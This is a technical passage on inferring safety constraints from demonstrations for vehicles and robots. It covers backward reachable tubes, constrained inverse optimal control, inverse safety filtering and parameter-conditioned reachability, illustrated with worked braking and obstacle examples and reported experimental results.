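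Finite scores also help, because the expert brakes near the wall and so spends more time there than the unconstrained learner, which correctly lowers the scores. Around the 4 m mark, the expert spends 0.125 seconds on each metre, or 3.3% of her 3.8-second run, while the learner spends 0.05 seconds, or 1.7% of its 3-second run. Yang and Sibai's squared-error classifier gives 4 m a score of about −0.33, well below their thresholds of 0.3 to 0.6. With the full state as input, however, the score for being at 4 m and 20 m/s would be 1.

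The demonstrations still have to reach the wall. If every recorded task ends at least one metre away, the learner has no expert data for the last metre and infers a wall that is a metre too thick.

The wind experiment would be an easy place to test the idea. Both simulated vehicles can drive away from the obstacle faster than the wind can push them back, so a vehicle right beside it is safe if it faces outward. If some demonstrations start there, networks that take only the $x$ and $y$ coordinates as input should infer the same circle for the agile and the non-agile vehicle. The existing demonstrations might be enough for a first attempt. Anwar and colleagues already used only these two coordinates when they transferred a constraint from Ant to Point, but the two sets hardly differ for that constraint.

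Leaving speed out of the constraint requires the designer to know in advance that failure does not depend on it. That is reasonable when the failure is hitting a tree, but not in the off-road driving example in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, where the vehicle has to avoid terrain that would flip it over. Whether a steep bank flips a vehicle depends on the vehicle's speed and how high its weight sits. If one careful driver crept across the bank, a constraint on position alone would mark it as safe for everyone at any speed. Including too many features makes the inferred set too large, which lowers reward unnecessarily, but including too few can make it too small, which is dangerous.

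Even with well-chosen features, the inferred constraint may still depend partly on the demonstrator's dynamics, because a position is cleared only if the demonstrator can get there safely at some speed and heading. Suppose the demonstrator is a car that can't stop or reverse, and a dead-end street is narrower than its turning circle. The car would never enter the street, so the whole street would look forbidden, although a delivery van could reverse out of it.

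The paper's second condition is that the target system must be able to match the expert's behaviour on the features. A truck can keep its distance from the wall above zero, as a car can, if it plans further ahead. It could not match the car on a feature such as "distance at which braking began", because it would not stop in time if it braked as late as the car does.

Features can also account for the difference in width between the car and the truck. The constraint could refer to points on the ground instead of the vehicle's centre, and a point would count as clear if any vehicle's body had passed over it. The planner would then check the truck's outline against the ground that remains forbidden.

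### Explaining behaviour with a model of the dynamics

A driver who starts braking 25 m from a wall may be avoiding something at that distance, or her brakes may need 25 m to stop the car before the wall. An observer who knows her brakes can at least consider the second explanation. Chou and colleagues use a known model of the vehicle in this way, counting a route that better meets the driver's objective as evidence of a constraint only if the vehicle could physically have driven it.

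A learner can locate the violation within a run that outperforms the demonstration by holding most of the demonstration fixed and changing only a short stretch. If only one point has changed, that point must be unsafe. This works best with agile systems, since a vehicle with a lot of momentum can't move one point of its path without changing the points around it.

The inference depends on how close the expert's route is to the fastest safe one. If she may be up to 10% slower than the best safe route, a 13-second crossing of the forest shows only that routes faster than 11.8 seconds are unsafe. It still shows that the 10-second line through the trunk is unsafe, but not that a 12-second alternative is. Chou and colleagues let the designer assign routes like the 12-second one a probability of being unsafe.

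*Constrained inverse optimal control* uses the expert's optimality more directly. It treats the demonstration as the solution of an optimisation problem and looks for the constraint that would make it one. The expert maximises total reward subject to the dynamics, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and the unknown constraint, $c(s_t, a_t) \le 0$. Both go into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L = -\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nu_t^{\top}\big(s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t)\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \lambda_t\, c(s_t, a_t).$$

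At time $t$, the multiplier $\nu_t$ measures how much the expert would gain if the next state shifted slightly from the one the dynamics produce. The multiplier $\lambda_t$ measures how much she would gain from relaxing the unknown constraint slightly at that time.

Under mild regularity conditions, an optimal run has multipliers that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These require that the gradient of $L$ with respect to every state and action is zero, the run obeys $c \le 0$, no $\lambda_t$ is negative, and $\lambda_t$ can be positive only when $c = 0$. The learner knows the reward, the dynamics and the run, and solves for the multipliers and the constraint.

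Suppose a driver wants to park against a wall as soon as possible, and her bumper may touch the wall but not push into it. She drives at 20 m/s, brakes fully from 25 m away and comes to rest against the wall. If the constraint is the wall, $\lambda_t$ is zero during the 2.5 seconds of braking, because she is not touching the wall, and becomes positive only when she arrives. The multipliers $\nu_t$ link each moment to the next, so they carry the wall's effect back to the moment when she had to start braking. The wall is therefore enough to explain the braking, and no states in front of it need to be forbidden.

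But the BRT also explains the braking. Suppose the learner chooses among rules of the form $\theta v^2 - d \le 0$, where $d$ is the distance, $v$ is the speed and $\theta$ is unknown. With $\theta = 0$, the rule forbids only pushing into the wall. With $\theta = 1/16$, it also forbids every state from which the car could not stop in time, and the driver is on the boundary of that set while she brakes. Every value from 0 to 1/16 permits the same drives, so the demonstration is optimal under all of them. The demonstration rules out only larger values, because it would violate the corresponding rules.

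Modelling the dynamics therefore does not remove the ambiguity by itself. It lets the learner explain early braking with a constraint on position alone, but the designer still has to restrict the learner to constraints of that kind. If the designer allows only constraints of the form $\theta - d \le 0$, the learner recovers the wall, because $\theta = 0$ is the only value that explains where the demonstrator stopped.

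### Learning the dynamics as well

Constrained inverse optimal control has usually required known, smooth dynamics. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a neural network to the expert's own transitions and use it in place of $f$. They test one version for constraints of known shape and another for constraints of unknown shape.

When the constraint's shape is known, the program solves for one number. It minimises the squared gradient of the Lagrangian over the demonstrations, and the either-or condition on $\lambda_t$ makes this a mixed-integer program, which standard solvers can handle. One expert run per system was enough to fit the dynamics and recover the number. For a simulated swimmer and a quadcopter, the number was the radius of a round obstacle with a known centre. For two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt, it was the position of a line they must not cross. ICSDICE,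 an earlier method used for comparison, also receives runs that may break the constraint.

| System | True value | Zhang and colleagues | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, radius | 0.20 | 0.22 | not tested |
| Quadcopter, radius | 8 | 8 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah, line | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt, line | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

Three of the four values are close. On BlockedAnt, the inferred constraint forbids almost a full unit of safe ground, which the researchers link to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions poorly. ICSDICE erred by a similar amount in the dangerous direction. All of these constraints depend only on position, so the results are failure sets by construction. They show that the method can measure a known kind of obstacle through a learned dynamics model, but not that it would recover the obstacle rather than the BRT if both were available.

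In the version for unknown shapes, a neural network represents the constraint, and training combines the optimality conditions with the imagined higher-reward runs. Training with the full conditions, in which the multipliers $\nu_t$ link neighbouring moments, failed numerically on two tasks and made the reward collapse on the others. The researchers therefore weakened the conditions by treating each transition separately, with its own multiplier. A wall can then no longer explain braking that begins 2.5 seconds earlier, so there is less reason to expect this version to return the failure set.

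The imagined runs also extend the learned constraint beyond the failure set. Each run changes the expert's actions over 24 steps, and the program keeps it if its reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come, is higher than the expert's. Such a run may violate the constraint at only one step, but training raises the average score over all 24, so it also raises the scores of states that lead up to the violation. On HalfCheetah, none of the selected runs violated the constraint at the first step, while 83% did at the last.

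The researchers compared, on a separate dataset of imperfect runs, the share of steps allowed by the learned constraint with the share allowed by the true one. The learned constraint allowed less on all five robot tasks, for example 36% instead of 51% on HalfCheetah and 24% instead of 45% on a hopping robot. The learned forbidden sets were therefore too large on this measure, as they would be if they included part of the BRT. Ordinary errors in placing the boundary could also explain this, and the researchers did not compute a BRT for comparison.

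Their ablations removed parts of the training to show what each part contributes. Trained with the imagined runs alone, the network ranked safe and unsafe states well but rejected every step in the dataset. Trained with the optimality conditions alone, it allowed too much on four of the five tasks and ranked states little better than chance on four. Training with both came closest to allowing the right share.

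The resulting policies were safer than those from ICSDICE on every task. The number of violating steps in a 1,000-step run fell from 82 to 15 on BlockedAnt and from 83 to 54 on HalfCheetah. Across all tasks, the reductions ranged from 35% to 97%, with the largest on a task with a speed limit, where the BRT and the failure set nearly coincide. Reward rose on two tasks and fell on the others.

The maze experiment comes closest to measuring the shape of the inferred set. A point with momentum had to get around obstacles of four shapes. The true constraint depended only on position, but the learner was not told this. On average, the area shared by the inferred and true regions was 71% of the area they covered together, compared with 43% for ICSDICE. But the researchers evaluated the constraint only at zero velocity. A stationary point can stay where it is, so at zero velocity the BRT and the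 obstacle are the same set, and we can't tell from the score which one the network learned.

A check at higher speed would be easy to add. Under the published dynamics, the point's steady top speed along an axis is about 0.67, and it needs about 0.09 units to stop from that speed. The evaluation grid has a spacing of 0.0125, so the BRT at that speed would extend about seven cells beyond the obstacle. As the speed rose, the network's forbidden region would grow by that much if it had learned the BRT and stay the same if it had learned the obstacle.

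### When the dynamics model is wrong

Errors in the learner's dynamics model cause errors in the inferred constraint. Suppose a learner sees a car begin full braking at 20 m/s and places a wall one stopping distance ahead. If it knows that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², it correctly places the wall 25 m away. If it believes the deceleration is 10 m/s², it places the wall at 20 m, and a car that relied on this would only be overcautious. If it believes the deceleration is 7 m/s², it places the wall at about 29 m, about 4 m beyond the real one.

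Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for constraints of known shape. Let $\hat{\psi}$ be the weights of the learned dynamics network and $\psi$ some nearby weights. The recovered parameters and multipliers, together written $z^\star$, then satisfy

$$\lVert z^\star(\psi) - z^\star(\hat{\psi}) \rVert \le K\, \lVert \psi - \hat{\psi} \rVert + \text{second-order terms},$$

where $K$ can be computed at the solution found. Small errors in the dynamics therefore cause proportionally small errors in the constraint. The bound is local and does not cover a model that is badly wrong. It also requires every part of the constraint to be clearly active or clearly inactive, and the equations to have a single solution in the neighbourhood. The braking rule $\theta v^2 - d \le 0$ would fail this last requirement, since a whole range of $\theta$ fits. The researchers did not run an experiment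 with deliberately wrong dynamics.

The optimality conditions also depend on the reward, and the experiments did include a wrong one. Replacing the true reward with a network trained only to match its values raised HalfCheetah's violations from 54 to 134 steps per run. Training the network to match the reward's gradient as well lowered them to 51. The conditions involve gradients, so a model that predicts rewards accurately can still cause errors in the learned constraints if its predictions change at the wrong rate from one state to the next.

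### Locating an obstacle from one corrected action

More knowledge about the demonstrator can reduce the data needed to a single action. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two robots that carry a piece of furniture together, where only one knows about an obstacle. That robot plans an action and passes it through a safety filter, which makes the smallest change needed to make the action safe. Its partner knows the planned action, sees the corrected one, and works out where the obstacle is.

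The obstacle is a circle with an unknown centre $o$ and a known safety radius $r$, described by $h(p) = \lVert p - o \rVert^2 - r^2$, where $p$ is the robot's position. The filter requires

$$h(p') \ge (1 - \gamma)\, h(p),$$

where $p'$ is the position after the next step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of $h$ that the robot may use up in one step. The KKT conditions for the filter give the solution in two parts.

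The first is the direction of the correction. The smallest change that satisfies the filter pushes the robot straight away from the centre, so the centre lies on the line through $p'$ in the opposite direction. This holds for a robot that can accelerate equally in every direction, and other robots need a known adjustment.

The distance follows from the filter's condition, which holds with equality whenever the filter changes the action. If $\hat{d}$ is the direction of the correction and $q$ is the distance from $p'$ to the centre, then

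$$\gamma q^2 - 2(1-\gamma)\,\big[(p - p') \cdot \hat{d}\,\big]\, q - (1-\gamma) \lVert p - p' \rVert^2 - \gamma r^2 = 0.$$

The first coefficient is positive and the last term is negative, so the equation has exactly one positive solution.

For example, let $r = 1$ m and $\gamma = 0.5$, and suppose the robot moves half a metre straight toward the obstacle in a step that the filter has corrected. The equation gives $q \approx 1.72$ m, compared with 1.31 m if the robot had moved only a quarter of a metre. A faster robot has to react from farther away, and the formula accounts for this without treating the obstacle as larger. A classifier given only the robot's states would attribute the same difference to a forbidden region that grows with speed.

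Nguyen and colleagues give three conditions that together are enough to determine the unknown parameters, at least locally, from one observation. The constraint must be active, so an obstacle that never makes the filter intervene stays unknown. The robot's controls must be able to push it in at least as many independent directions as there are unknown parameters, so the motion of a trolley on a straight rail can't determine both coordinates of an obstacle. The slope of $h$ must also change with each parameter. This last condition always holds for round and elliptical obstacles, and the solution is then globally unique.

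On flat ground, an unknown radius violates the second condition because there are three unknowns and at most two directions. A small obstacle nearby and a larger one farther away could produce the same correction. The inferred position also depends on the filter's settings. If the partner in the example above believed $\gamma$ was 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would place the centre 3.5 m away instead of 1.72 m.

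Carrying furniture complicates the inference because the robots must also keep a set distance from each other, which can change their actions too. With both constraints active, there is one more unknown than equations, so the researchers search numerically for a solution close to the one the simple formula gives. They prove that the search converges, but only for a problem with an added penalty for moving away from the starting guess, and the proof does not show that the answer is the obstacle's exact position.

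In 100 simulated runs with two or three random obstacles each, the robots discovered 90% of the obstacles, with an average position error of 0.001 and an average of 0.1 collisions. A general-purpose optimiser that searched for the obstacle position by trial discovered 80%, but also inferred about seven nonexistent obstacles per run. Replacing the gradual filter with one that only forbids entering the circle cut the method's discovery rate to 19%. That filter acts at the last moment, when the partner may already have hit the obstacle.

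The method also ran on two four-legged robots joined by a rope. The rear robot had information about an obstacle, or a gap between two walls, and the front robot inferred it in time to steer around the obstacle or through the gap. A motion-capture system tracked both robots, and each had direct access to the other's corrected actions.

This inference gives the position of an obstacle, which a robot with different dynamics could also use. The experiments did not test this, because they modelled all the robots in the same way. The method also avoids the ambiguity between the failure set and its BRT by assuming most of the answer, since the partner already knows the obstacle's shape and size, the dynamics, the planned action and the exact rule the demonstrator follows to keep its distance. A robot learning from a human driver would be given none of these, except perhaps the dynamics of the car.

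### Computing the tube for a new vehicle

Once a learner has the failure set, it no longer needs the demonstrator. An engineer computes the signed distance $h$ to the inferred failure set and runs a Hamilton-Jacobi solver with the new vehicle's dynamics, control limits and disturbances. For the wall, the solver would compute a 50 m tube for the truck at 20 m/s, whether the demonstrations came from a truck, a car or a sports car. If the new vehicle has a different shape, the engineer first adjusts $h$, which for a round robot only means subtracting its radius.

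Errors in the position of the failure set also have a bounded effect on the safety value $V$. The solver scores a run by the smallest value of $h$ along it. If the inferred $h$ is wrong by at most 1 m everywhere, every run's score is wrong by at most 1 m, and so is $V$, for any vehicle at any speed. An engineer can therefore stay safe by subtracting 1 m from $h$. A borrowed BRT allows no such fixed margin, because its shortfall grows with speed. Subtracting a margin from $h$ works when an edge is slightly out of place, but it does not help much when the learner missed an obstacle, because $h$ is then wrong by the whole distance to the next obstacle.

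A separate computation for each vehicle is wasteful if there are many of them, or if one vehicle changes as it picks up loads or its brakes wear. The engineer can instead make the changing property part of the state. For the wall, the state becomes distance, speed and maximum braking $b$, with

$$\dot{d} = -v, \qquad \dot{v} = -a, \qquad \dot{b} = 0, \qquad 0 \le a \le b.$$

The last variable never changes during a run, so each value of $b$ has its own separate tube, and one solution contains all of them. For a moving vehicle and a long enough horizon, it is

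$$V(d, v, b) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Setting $b$ to 4 gives the truck's tube, and setting it to 8 gives the car's. A solution that takes $b$ as an input in this way is called a parameter-conditioned reachable set. If the engineer knows only that a loaded truck brakes at between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s², using 3.5 gives a safe stopping distance, which is 57 m at 20 m/s.

Adding $b$ as a grid dimension with 100 points makes the grid 100 times larger. Solving for three vehicles separately would take only three of the smaller grids, so the combined solution is worthwhile only for large fleets or for properties that change often. A grid for a quadrotor with six state variables is already too large to add another, so the engineer would have to train a neural network that takes the parameters as additional inputs and accept an approximate BRT. For systems with three or four variables, it may be simpler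 to recompute the BRT on board, as Weekly and Bayen propose.
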